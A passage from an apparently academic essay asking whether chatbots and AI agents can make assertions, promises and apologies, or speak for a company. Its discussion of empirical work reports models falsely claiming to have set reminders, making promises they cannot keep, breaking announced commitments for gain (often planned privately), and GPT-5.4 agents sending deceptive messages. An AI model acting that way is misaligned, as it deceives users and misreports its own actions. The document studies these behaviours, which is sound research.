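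This seems a good reply, but it changes the argument. The clerk now differs from the thermometer because he has a life that can go better or worse, not because he cares what customers think of him. It is less clear why making a claim about a parcel would require such a life. The practice of assertion would probably collapse if no speaker had anything to lose by being wrong, but that doesn't mean every speaker must have something to lose. Similarly, a market doesn't have to expel the one trader who is too rich to care about his profits. A sceptic might accept this and add that the practice can survive only a limited number of such speakers. That would be a reason to worry about millions of chatbots, but it would not show that their outputs are not assertions.

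Much therefore depends on what counts as having interests. Butlin and Viebahn offer no theory of this, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They saw little reason to think that chatbots of the time met either condition. *Ergo* accepted their paper in April 2024, when chatbots usually answered questions and kept no memory of them. The table applies their test to three systems. The agent column extends their argument to a hypothetical case in which a shop has given an AI agent a store of notes and a standing task.

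| Requirement | Base model, after pretraining only | Chatbot trained for correctness | AI agent with memory in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs function to describe | No: it continues a news report or a fairy tale equally readily | Perhaps | Perhaps, and more plausibly if it works from live records |
| Others track its credibility | They could, but it has no settled role in which to be reliable | Yes | Yes, for this particular deployment as well as for the model |
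| It is sensitive to this | No | Perhaps, through ratings during training | Perhaps after training too, if it records complaints and acts on them |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | No | Little reason to think so | Disputed |

Suppose the shop tells the agent to keep customers informed, and withdraws its access to the messaging tool if too many customers report errors. A customer complains that her parcel never left. The agent finds that the early-morning scans are often wrong, stores a note about them, and from then on checks a second record before telling anyone a parcel has gone. Losing credibility is bad for the agent in a limited sense, because if it keeps making mistakes, it will lose the tool and can no longer do what it has been trying to do.

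A critic will say that this agent is only a more complicated thermometer. A thermostat also "tries" to keep a room warm, and we don't harm it by cutting off the gas. The comparison would be harder to sustain if the agent gave things up to protect its record, for instance by using some of a limited budget on extra checks that nobody had asked for. Some philosophers would still insist that caring requires feeling, but Butlin and Viebahn offer consciousness and caring as alternatives, so on their terms a system might have interests without feeling anything. An agent like this one doesn't clearly pass their test, but the third part of the test is a much more open question for it than for the chatbots they were discussing.

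### Correction or punishment?

Developers retrain models that give too many false answers, and customers abandon such models. Schlangen considers whether these responses amount to the sanctions that chatbots are said to escape, and finds "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". An individual customer who was misled can't do anything that would affect the system.

That can't be the whole problem, since it is also true of a large newspaper. A reader who cancels her subscription over a false story makes no perceptible difference, yet the newspaper still asserted the story. It matters more whether retraining is bad for the model. If a shop sends its careless clerk on a course, the course may be a punishment because it takes up his Saturday and embarrasses him. Without such burdens, it would only improve his work. Retraining likewise improves a model's answers, and it is a penalty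 only if the model already has interests that retraining sets back. So the appeal to retraining presupposes that the third condition is met and can't be a way around it.

It is also unclear who receives the penalty. The run of the model that misled the customer ended when she closed the window, and retraining produces a successor with different weights. An agent with memory is easier to single out, because a continuing deployment has its own notes and record of complaints, and the shop can restrict only that deployment.

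### Persons, organisms and mutual respect

Schlangen himself argues that language models can't make assertions because assertion requires personhood and they are not persons. He says a commitment is only a commitment if breaking it can have consequences. These range from mild annoyance to the loss of one's freedom, and he thinks only a person can face them. He contrasts a person, who has one body, keeps herself going, and can die, with a chatbot, which others maintain and can restore from a backup. It is also unclear whether "the chatbot" refers to a model or to one of the many copies running at once. A person is free and has rights and obligations, while a chatbot is somebody's property.

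According to Schlangen, a chatbot produces only an imitation of assertion, which he writes as *assertion′*. This imitation can change what a customer believes but doesn't entitle her to the belief, so she is unexpectedly left "holding the buck". He limits his argument to theories that define assertion by commitments or constitutive rules, so it doesn't challenge the view that to assert is to express a belief.

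The items on his list are not equally relevant. People whom the law treated as property without rights could still tell the truth and lie, so being free in that sense can't be a condition of asserting. Companies make claims all the time, though they have no single body and need not die. Schlangen answers that a legal person's responsibility ultimately falls on natural persons, such as its chief executive. That may be so, but it shows only that *somebody* must be answerable for an assertion, not that the speaker must be. This leaves his point that a person "has reasons to care for itself" and is therefore open to sanction, which is close to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, as Schlangen notes.

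Reto Gubelmann reached a similar verdict in 2024. He argues that using language is a way of acting, and that language models can't act because they have no intentions. According to Williams and Bayne, he also stresses that models lack intrinsic interests. In his view, only autonomous organisms, which maintain and direct themselves, can have intentions, whereas a model is a mechanism that others use for their own purposes. Monti raises a related objection in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. Chatbots adapt to what users type, but they don't reflect on the norms they act under and change course accordingly, as Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication requires.

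The problem with Gubelmann's argument is its inference that anything with intentions must be an organism. An organism's need to stay alive may well explain why anything matters to it. But a company can intend to open a new depot, and it isn't an organism, even if its directors are. If a company can have intentions, we need a further reason to think that a system that plans, checks its progress and revises its plans can't have them. Gubelmann put "for now" in his title, so he did not mean the exclusion to be permanent.

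The most unusual of these arguments is Mahrad Almotahari's, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He starts from how people pass on knowledge when all goes well. A cooperative speaker takes account of the other person's purpose in the conversation when deciding what to say. Almotahari calls this disposition *discursive respect*. This respect need not involve admiration. He borrows Stephen Darwall's example of a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook, meaning that he would be in trouble if he ignored it. But in a cooperative activity, respect calls for respect in return. If a clerk takes trouble to find out what a customer needs to know, and the customer feeds him nonsense for her own amusement, she is "mooching" off him.

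He then argues that if a chatbot had discursive respect for the customer, she would owe it the same respect in return. She doesn't owe it any, so it has no such respect for her and isn't a cooperative speaker. On his view, asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively, so the chatbot can't assert.

One objection is that sullen and hostile people make assertions, as a witness does when he testifies under questioning by a lawyer he hates. Almotahari replies that we should study assertion through its best instances, as chemists study gold through pure samples, and that he requires only the ability to cooperate, which the witness has. The chatbot's defenders might also reply that it has "quasi-respect", a state that plays the same role as respect without the human associations. Almotahari rejects this because he thinks that real respect gives whoever has it a claim to be respected,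 and that no state of a present-day model does so.

The argument is weakest where it infers what dispositions a chatbot has from what we owe it. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something appropriately in deliberation and to act on that. A chatbot that asks a customer which of her two parcels she means seems, at least from outside, to have that disposition. Perhaps she owes it nothing for a different reason, which is that it gives up nothing to help her. Almotahari would resist this, since he holds that mooching can be unfair even when it doesn't interfere with anyone's goals. But someone who buys a round of drinks normally gives something up, and it is hard to feel that a customer has exploited a system that had nothing to give up. If so, the chatbot might be cooperative even though she owes it nothing.

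### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

One piece of evidence on whether language models grasp what assertion requires of a speaker involves a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true together. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. The oddity should disappear if she is only reading the words aloud.

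Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They built three kinds of sentence from 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and asked whether it made sense. They ran every model with and without intermediate reasoning.

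Every model except Claude Haiku with reasoning ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore's sentence between the sensible one and the contradiction. Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make the models more willing to accept it, so they were not just recognising a familiar string. When Robin was reading from a worksheet in class and adding her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the sensible sentence. So the models distinguish asserting from reading aloud, which is more than we would expect from a purely verbal association.

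Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about Robin. They used a standard model of communication in which a speaker picks a sentence to suit her situation and a listener works backwards from the sentence to the situation. With all situations equally likely beforehand, their version for the speaker is:

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / n(u)

Here A(s, u) is 1 if the norms of what Robin is doing allow her to say sentence u in situation s, and 0 if they don't. The number of situations in which u would be literally true is n(u), so dividing by it favours more informative sentences. The listener's estimate of the situation, L(s | u), is proportional to S(u | s). If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears her say it should rule that situation out.

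In the simplest example, the choice of norm affects whether Robin may say, "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

| Robin's situation | If she may say anything true | If she may assert only what her evidence justifies | If she may assert only what she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has good evidence and believes it | No | No | No |
| It is closed, but she has no evidence and no view | Yes | No | No |
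| It is closed and her evidence shows it, but she can't help believing that it isn't | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is open, and she is reading aloud a note that says it is closed | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last situation she isn't asserting, so the norms of assertion don't restrict her. "The gate is closed" is true in three of the four situations and Moore's sentence in two, which gives them weights of 1/3 and 1/2. The speaker in the model therefore says "The gate is closed" 40% of the time and Moore's sentence 60% of the time.

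For the full experiment, the researchers collected thousands of suggestions from the models about why Robin might have said each sentence, and sorted them into twelve situations. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. Most of the models expected her to assert what she believed, even when her evidence was against it. But when they interpreted her words as a listener would, they often traced Moore's sentence to situations in which, by their own ratings, she would never have said it. With reasoning on, they did this for between 27% and 58% of such situations, depending on the model family, which was more often than with reasoning off.

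The written reasoning suggests how the models reached their answers. In 70% of the traces produced without context, the models cited Moore's paradox or a rule that assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None of the traces worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and that larger proprietary models might behave differently.

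Even perfect reasoning about Robin would not show that the norm applies to a model's own claims. A foreign lawyer can understand a country's tax code perfectly without owing any tax there. People can also be bound by a rule they don't know or haven't reasoned out for themselves. A driver who has never heard of the speed limit still has to obey it, and a clerk who learned from the staff handbook that he mustn't guess is as answerable as one who worked it out by imagining how customers feel. So the finding that models recall a rule is not strong evidence that the norm doesn't bind them, nor is their skill in telling assertion from recitation strong evidence that it does.

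Someone's grasp of a norm can make it worthwhile to hold them to it. There is little point in telling a parrot that it shouldn't have said the parcel had left, whereas a chatbot can respond to the complaint by checking the record again and withdrawing the claim. Evidence about how a model treats its *own* statements is therefore more relevant than its opinions about Robin. The experiments in which a model's internal judgement of truth predicted whether it would retract an answer provide such evidence, but they don't show whether the customer's complaint reaches anything that will be worse off for having misled her. That depends on how the shop and the developer have set the system up, and on whether the system has interests that they could affect.

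## Can an AI system owe what it promises?

When a clerk tells a customer that her parcel has left, he can do everything that assertion requires of him by the time he sends the message. If he also promises to message her when it reaches the depot, he owes her something he can't do until later. Even if a chatbot could make the assertion, it might therefore be unable to make the promise, perhaps because nothing would still exist later to owe the message.

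### What a promise adds

The clerk's duty not to lie protects everyone he talks to, but he owes the message only to this customer. Philosophers call this a directed obligation. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, suggests testing for one by asking whether anyone has special standing to resent a failure or forgive it. In her example, a doctor on a plane ignores a passenger's medical emergency so she won't miss any of her film. Everyone on board may criticise her, but only the sick passenger can forgive her. Similarly, the customer's sister may think the clerk is unreliable, but only the customer can forgive him for not sending the message.

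The customer can also release the clerk from his promise beforehand. If she writes "Don't bother, I'm already at the depot", he no longer owes her anything. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that a promise gives the other person "temporary authority or sovereignty" over some matter. Stephen Darwall adds that the customer could have refused the promise, as one can refuse a gift.

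A customer who releases a clerk from a promise to message her leaves him free to send the message anyway, but if she cancels an automatic alert, she prevents it from being sent. So a "Cancel alert" button gives her control over the shop's system without showing that the system owed her anything.

A promise also creates more than a duty not to mislead. In another of Liberman's examples, a man tells his elderly neighbour that he has resolved to mow the neighbour's lawn if the neighbour agrees, and the neighbour's landscaper overhears. If the man changes his mind, he need only warn the landscaper in time, but the neighbour, who agreed to the plan, could reasonably resent him even after a warning. Suppose a chatbot writes to the customer an hour later, "I won't be able to message you after all." That would be enough if the chatbot had only made a forecast, because she can still change her plans,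 but she could still object if it had made a promise.

A promisor who breaks a promise must normally do something further, such as apologise or make up for a loss. Since he has to perform or make amends after he makes the promise, he must still exist then, or someone else must take over what he owes.

### Where the obligation comes from

Philosophers disagree about why promises are binding, and their explanations demand different things of the promisor.

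Hume and John Rawls explain the duty to keep promises by appealing to the practice of promising. Hume thought that people keep their word at first because each sees that he gains from a practice in which everyone does, and that moral feeling then reinforces this interest. Rawls argued from fairness that anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a just institution must do his part under its rules. If promising is such an institution, someone who profits from other people's trust and then breaks his word is a free rider.

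A shop's chatbot uses the practice of promising, since customers rely on its promises partly because people usually keep theirs, but the shop gets the benefit. An AI agent working for the shop might benefit more directly, for instance if another agent gave it information in return for a promise to share its own. Even so, Rawls requires that the benefit be accepted voluntarily, and the agent may have had no choice about trading information. It is also unclear whether something that advances a goal set by the shop benefits the agent.

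T. M. Scanlon objected that theories of this kind misidentify the victim of a broken promise. If the message never comes, the clerk has mainly wronged the customer, not everyone who relies on promises. Scanlon also imagined two strangers from different societies, each with a hunting weapon that has landed on the other's side of a river. They promise to return each other's weapons, although they share no practice of promising.

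Scanlon's own explanation is that the promisor has invited the other person to feel assured. In outline, his Principle F applies to a speaker who:

- voluntarily and intentionally leads someone to expect that he will do something unless she agrees to his not doing it;
- knows that she wants to be assured of this;
- aims to assure her, and has good reason to believe that he has succeeded.

She must know that he has these beliefs and intentions, he must intend her to know it, and both must be aware of this. If so, he must do what he said, unless he has a special justification or she consents to his not doing it. These conditions require a good understanding of another mind, so anyone who accepts Tiehen's argument that language models lack a theory of mind will conclude that a chatbot can't meet them.

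A well-known objection to theories like Scanlon's is that they are circular. A customer normally expects the clerk to message her because she thinks he has an obligation to. If that obligation comes from her expectation, she needs some other reason to expect the message. With a chatbot she may have one, since she may know that it has set up an alert and that alerts usually work. But then she is relying on it as she relies on an alarm clock, which owes her nothing. On a stricter version of the theory, a promise invites *trust*, which involves some faith in the speaker's character, and she doesn't need that faith to expect an alert from a chatbot.

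According to Joseph Raz and David Owens, people have a power to bind themselves simply by communicating that they are doing so, and they have it because it is valuable. For Raz, it gives people more control over their lives by letting them cooperate and form relationships that depend on commitment. A chatbot has no obvious life to control, although Raz thinks that institutions can have such powers for a somewhat different reason. For Owens, the power serves the interest of the person who receives the promise. People often want authority over what someone else will do for its own sake, not just so that they know what to expect. Owens's account seems easier to extend to chatbots, because a customer might well want a say in whether the system messages her. But a button could give her that control, whereas authority seems to require a system that can recognise it.

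Raz also holds that a promise gives the promisor a reason to do what he promised and a further reason to set aside many of the considerations against doing it. A clerk who weighs a promised message against a slightly longer break, and chooses the break, has misunderstood what he took on. Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to send fewer messages, and the agent drops promised and routine messages alike whenever this helps it reach the target. On Raz's account, the agent is not treating its promises as promises, even if it gives them some weight. An agent that dropped only routine messages to meet the target would behave more as Raz describes. But an engineer could easily write a rule that produces this behaviour, so the behaviour alone would not show that the agent recognised an obligation.

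Liberman thinks each of these theories fails to explain some real promises. A con man who passes through a remote town may have no selfish reason to repay the locals. A notorious promise-breaker may raise no expectations. Someone who borrows her brother's baseball glove may promise to look after it just to reassure him. She foresees that the promise will oblige her but doesn't intend it to.

On Liberman's theory, a promise expresses a resolution, which is an intention that the speaker will not give up just because she gets a better offer. The resolution depends on the other person's acceptance. Liberman argues that anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as though she were in it, whether or not she is, partly because we can't read minds, so it would be unfair to make the hearer find out who is sincere.

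This theory is the most favourable to chatbots, since a speaker can take on an obligation without resolving anything or intending to be obliged. The argument from fairness also applies to the customer, who can't see whether the chatbot has set up an alert. But Liberman requires a promisor to recognise that she is making a promise. Otherwise, telling a personal trainer "I've resolved to train five times a week if you'll work with me" would count as promising. She also thinks that resolutions are binding because abandoning them without good reason undermines one's long-term plans. A chatbot that answers one message and stops seems to have no such plans, though an agent with a standing task might. Her theory also explains only a fairly weak obligation, like the one you would have after promising a stranger on a delayed flight that you would write the airline a bad review.

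### Who would owe the message?

Computer scientists define commitments precisely so that software agents can keep track of them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a definition with six parts, which they take from earlier research on software agents:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In the parcel case, the creditor is the customer and the action is sending her a message. The condition is that someone scans the parcel at the depot, the window might be the following hour, and the release might be a reply saying she no longer needs the message. The debtor is harder to identify. A programmer can name anything as the debtor, and the formula includes no test of whether the thing named can owe anything.

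Suppose the shop's chatbot calls itself Penny. The party that owes what was promised could be the conversation, the model, the Penny persona, or the deployed agent, meaning the model together with the shop's instructions, stored notes and tools. The table shows what would happen to each before the parcel arrives.

| Possible debtor | The customer closes the window | The shop replaces the model | The shop copies the agent |
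|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | It ends | It is already over | It is already over, though each copy may have a record of it |
| The model | It survives, but keeps no record of her | It no longer works for the shop | The same model runs both copies |
| The persona | It survives | It survives if the shop keeps the name | Both copies call themselves Penny |
| The deployed agent | It survives with whatever notes it stored | It may survive if the new model takes over the notes and the task | Two agents have the same note |

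The customer dealt with the conversation, which ends before the message is due. The model lasts longer, but it may also be answering the customers of thousands of other shops. If the model owed her the message, a run helping a rival shop's customer would be a run of her debtor, even though it would have no information about her and no way to reach her. If the shop changed suppliers, nobody would tell her to seek the message from the old model.

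A persona can't do anything by itself, just as Sherlock Holmes can't owe a reader money. It may be better to think of Penny as a position, like that of a shop manager. When a manager promises a refund and then leaves, we expect the next manager to honour it, because the first one made the promise as manager. But we expect this because the shop is responsible for what its managers promise, so on this view the shop would also owe what Penny promises.

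The deployed agent is the best candidate. It can keep a note, notice the scan and send the message, and it might survive a change of model as a company survives a change of staff. But the new model would have to treat its predecessor's commitments as its own, not just read the old notes. The shop could decide whether it did by changing a line in the model's instructions, whereas a person can't get out of a debt that way.

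Losing the note does not necessarily end the agent's obligation, since people are still bound by promises they have forgotten. If the customer came back with a copy of the conversation, the agent could rely on that instead of memory, accept that it had made the promise, and send the message.

Copying is stranger, because it doesn't happen to people. Suppose the shop copies its agent, including its notes, before Christmas. The customer should get only one message, so perhaps both copies owe her the same one, and either can send it for both. Two people who take out a loan together can be in a similar position. If the copies share a record of commitments, telling one of them not to bother seems to release the other too. If they don't, she may still get a message from the copy she didn't tell. The shared record therefore seems more important than which copy she talks to, and the shop controls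 that record.

These puzzles don't show that a machine can't be a debtor. Companies merge, split up and replace all their staff, and their creditors can still find out whom to pursue because legislators and judges have worked out rules for such cases. AI agents would need similar rules before a customer could say with any confidence which agent owed her a message.

### Being able, being likely and being obliged

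Some computer scientists use the word "promise" without implying that anyone owes anything. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) recommends describing systems of artificial agents in terms of promises rather than obligations. Promises then serve to reduce uncertainty and manage trust and expectations. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) likewise treats a promise as a one-sided statement of intent, and a contract as an agreement made up of many promises in both directions.

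This is a sensible way to design a network, and a chatbot can clearly make promises in this sense. But the 2014 paper also accepts that obligations exist among people. The customer is a person, and she wants to know whether she has a right to complain.

To answer her, we have to distinguish being able to do something, being likely to do it and being obliged to do it.

| | Able? | Likely? | Obliged? |
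|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen timer that someone has set for six o'clock | Yes | Yes | No |
| A borrower who has lost all his money | No | No | Yes |
| A swindler with the money in his pocket | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot that has set up an alert | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A chatbot with no way to send messages later | No | No | Disputed |

Better tools and training can change a chatbot's answers in the first two columns without affecting the third. Recent experiments mostly concern what systems can do and are likely to do.

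### Promises that nothing can carry out

Many chatbots run only when someone writes to them. If one of these offers to remind a user about the rent tomorrow, no reminder will come. Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*, a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or surrounding software can carry out. Anyone who knows how the system works can detect an empty commitment as soon as it is made, unlike a broken promise.

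The researchers put together 293 requests for something to happen later. Some asked for a reminder, an alert when a program finished running, or a call from staff. Others asked the system to send a summary the next day or to remember an allergy. They tried the requests in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three respectively added a scheduler, a memory that lasted between conversations, and a way to pass cases to human staff.

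In half of the conditions, the researchers told the model plainly what it could do after its reply. In the other half, which they consider realistic, the model had to work this out from its list of tools, if it had any. The model acted either as a general assistant or as a support agent for an energy company.

The study counted three kinds of failure: making an empty commitment, claiming to have done something the model hadn't done ("Reminder set"), and making a promise the model could have kept but failing to use the tool needed to keep it. The table shows how often four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed as general assistants when nobody had told them what they could do later.

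| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a lasting memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to reach staff | 23.7% |

Each tool removed only the failures it was relevant to. For example, models with a scheduler still promised to email people, which they couldn't do. Models also didn't always use the right tool when they had it. With a scheduler available, they made 7.6% of the promises that needed it without calling it, even after the researchers excluded replies that mainly asked for missing details.

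OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of responses when it had no tools. The rate was low mostly because the model explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before doing anything.

The open-weight models promised other people's actions more often when they played a support agent. Without tools, 27.3% of the support agent's commitments were that a colleague or team would do something, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's. In formal theories of commitment, an agent can't directly commit another agent. So a chatbot that writes "Someone will call you this afternoon" doesn't commit the staff to calling unless it has some authority over them or a way to pass on the request.

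Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models what they could do after replying reduced failures without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the right tool or admit that they couldn't help cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools and by 4.4 with a scheduler. With a scheduler, however, refusals of feasible requests rose by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and raised these refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. But the rewriting never added a missing tool call, so it removed promises the models wouldn't have kept without getting them to keep more.

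The exact rates are uncertain because they come from an automated checker, GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged its own replies. Two people labelled a sample of the open-weight models' responses and agreed closely. By their labels, the checker caught 92% of failures, but only 69% of the responses it flagged were failures. Allowing for these false alarms, the researchers estimate that the true rate behind the 45.9% figure is at least 31.5%.

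The requests also invited promises, and just over half came from templates. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools, the checker found only 2.7 empty commitments per thousand replies, and human reviewers confirmed 7 of the 49 they examined. The study therefore shows what models do when someone asks for later action, which users rarely did in those logs.

Someone can make a promise without being able to keep it. Suppose a man promises to drive his friend to the airport, not knowing that someone has stolen his car. He has still promised, even though Tang and colleagues cite Searle for the idea that a promise presupposes the ability to perform. When he finds out, he should ring her and help her find a taxi. A chatbot that promises to message a customer but lacks a messaging tool might be like him if it will run again and can tell her about the problem. If it will never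 run again, it can't discover that anything has gone wrong, so it is much harder to think of it as owing her a message.

### Promises broken for gain

A system that can keep a promise may still be unlikely to do so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, using games in which players announce what they will do and then choose in private. In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives a diner $5 worth of enjoyment, and an expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill is $16 and each diner pays $3.20, so she gains $6.80 and the others gain only $1.80. If everyone switches, each gains only $2.

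Across six games of this general kind, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rate ranged from about 29% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models departed 72.9% of the time on average when they could benefit from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could benefit only at the group's expense. In most cases the models' written reasoning showed little or no recognition that they were going back on what they had announced.

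This is weak evidence about promising, because the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them. They also told the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for departing from an announcement. If a stranger told you that you had announced you would order the cheap dish, you probably wouldn't feel obliged to order it.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models write a private plan, make their own announcement and then act, over ten rounds. How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game about sharing effort, but broke 61.9% in a game where someone had to volunteer to accept a smaller payoff. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. In the games with the most broken announcements,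 over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan, although a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

Some of these breaches would be odd to resent because they left everyone better off. In the diners' game, the Llama models usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They all ended up about a dollar better off than if they had done what they said.

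Claude also changed its behavior with experience, breaking all its announcements in the first round of the diners' game but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted for all ten rounds. These models apparently had no shared practice of promising.

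Explicit payoffs and talk of strategy may encourage such behaviour, but they don't seem to be necessary for deception. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, the same researchers gave GPT-5.4 agents goals in the form of a story and never mentioned strategy or deception. Even when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive.

A high rate of broken promises is a good reason not to rely on a system, but it doesn't show that the system can't owe what it promises, since swindlers also break their promises and still owe what they promised. It would be more informative to test whether a model's announcement affects what it does, by having models play the same game with and without announcements. If a model that had announced "cheap" ordered the cheap dish no more often than one that had announced nothing, it would be hard to argue that it treated its word as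 a reason to act.

### Saying sorry and putting it right

Suppose no message came, the customer complains, and the chatbot replies that it is terribly sorry. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation with Microsoft Copilot that shows why we should be suspicious of such apologies. The user began by writing that a wrong answer from Copilot the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and said that the user's trust was important to it and that it wanted to help make things right. It was apologising for something it had no record of and that the user could have made up.

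Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, an ideal with twelve features. For instance, the person apologising gets the facts right, is responsible for the wrong, accepts blame for it, feels regret, and commits to reform and redress. Most human apologies fall short of this ideal too, so Magnus and colleagues give further arguments that chatbots can't apologise at all.

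They argue that apologising requires beliefs about oneself, whereas a chatbot writes "I" only because its training text is full of first-person language. They also think chatbots can't make plans or maintain long-term relationships, and point out that many lose all record of a conversation when the user closes it. Chatbots also tend to apologise for any complaint, justified or not.

Some philosophers think we can usefully pretend that chatbots make assertions, because the pretence directs us to facts about the world. Magnus and colleagues deny that pretending to receive an apology from a chatbot would help in the same way. We would learn only about an imaginary chatbot that felt sorry.

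Much of this depends on how the system is set up. Magnus and colleagues accept that some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, and that a better one might refuse to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, or give a credible sign that it would avoid similar errors. Its "sorry" would then carry some information about the world. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the customer's case and finds that nobody scanned the parcel at the depot. It tells her the parcel has been there since noon, arranges free delivery, and from then on checks a second record whenever a scan is late. Many customers would prefer this to a heartfelt apology from a clerk who did nothing.

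The agent has explained what happened, offered redress and changed how it works. But the shop pays for the redress, without the agent giving up anything of its own. A clerk would also use the shop's money for the delivery, but he could give up some of his own time too, by staying late to trace the parcel. The agent's change may not be very reliable either. If another copy of the agent handles her next order without access to the note about late scans, it may make the same mistake.

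Good repairs may also leave something unresolved between the customer and whoever let her down. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes gaps in responsibility for speech acts as inherently interpersonal and directed. If that is right, delivering the parcel does not necessarily close the gap. The customer can forgive a clerk by giving up her resentment towards him, which usually matters to both of them. It is much less clear what forgiving the agent would change, unless it has some interest in what she thinks of it. If she still feels owed an apology after the parcel arrives, she will probably ask the shop for one.

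## Who is bound when a machine speaks for a company?

A customer who can't get a worthwhile apology from a shop's chatbot will probably turn to the shop, which may have been the speaker anyway. People often act through others. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. If the shop (the principal) asserts "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" through its chatbot (the proxy), the shop has to answer for this proxy assertion, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or interests.

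### Flour and speeding fines

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied this idea to machines. Google Maps could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had ever considered, so he thinks the content came from the program and not from an engineer. But he finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise. He therefore divides the speaker's role between the machine, which supplies the words, and a person or company, which takes responsibility for them.

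He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. She needs only enough skill with words for this errand. If someone later asks why they bought wholewheat, Bart has to answer.

Nickel can also explain how a machine's output could be dishonest. He imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. The output is dishonest because the system is supposed to state the fastest route and someone has deliberately made it fail. Similarly, if a shop set up its chatbot to tell every customer that their parcel had left, whether or not it had, the shop would be lying.

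The comparison with Lisa makes machines seem more capable than Nickel claims, though, because she can speak for herself as well as for Bart. If she keeps some of the change and says that the flour cost more, she has lied to her father, and he will hold *her* to account. Nickel claims only that a machine can speak for someone else.

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) complain that Nickel leaves it unclear whether machines perform speech acts. He says that machines meet his conditions to a degree, but they object that nobody can promise to a degree. They compare two systems for policing German roads. Traffic I is a network of cameras that sends out letters telling drivers, for example, that they were doing 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and must pay 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts this. Its letters convey information because someone designed them to,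 much as a tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous. RobotCop is an imaginary robot that stops drivers, asks why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel think the best explanation of its behaviour would be that it has beliefs and objectives, and that it could therefore assert things and warn people on behalf of the police department.

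Strawson's account of speech acts seems to require speakers to intend that their audience recognise their intentions, and RobotCop has no such intention towards drivers. Green and Michel reply that a human proxy doesn't need one either. A tax official who writes to a taxpayer that she owes Missouri another $198 may give no thought to how she will interpret him. He still tells her what she owes, because the state has authorised him to write and is already committed to demanding the money.

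This makes it easier to be a proxy, but Green and Michel's argument covers only what the principal is already committed to. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop wasn't already committed to it, so the argument doesn't settle whether the shop has promised a refund.

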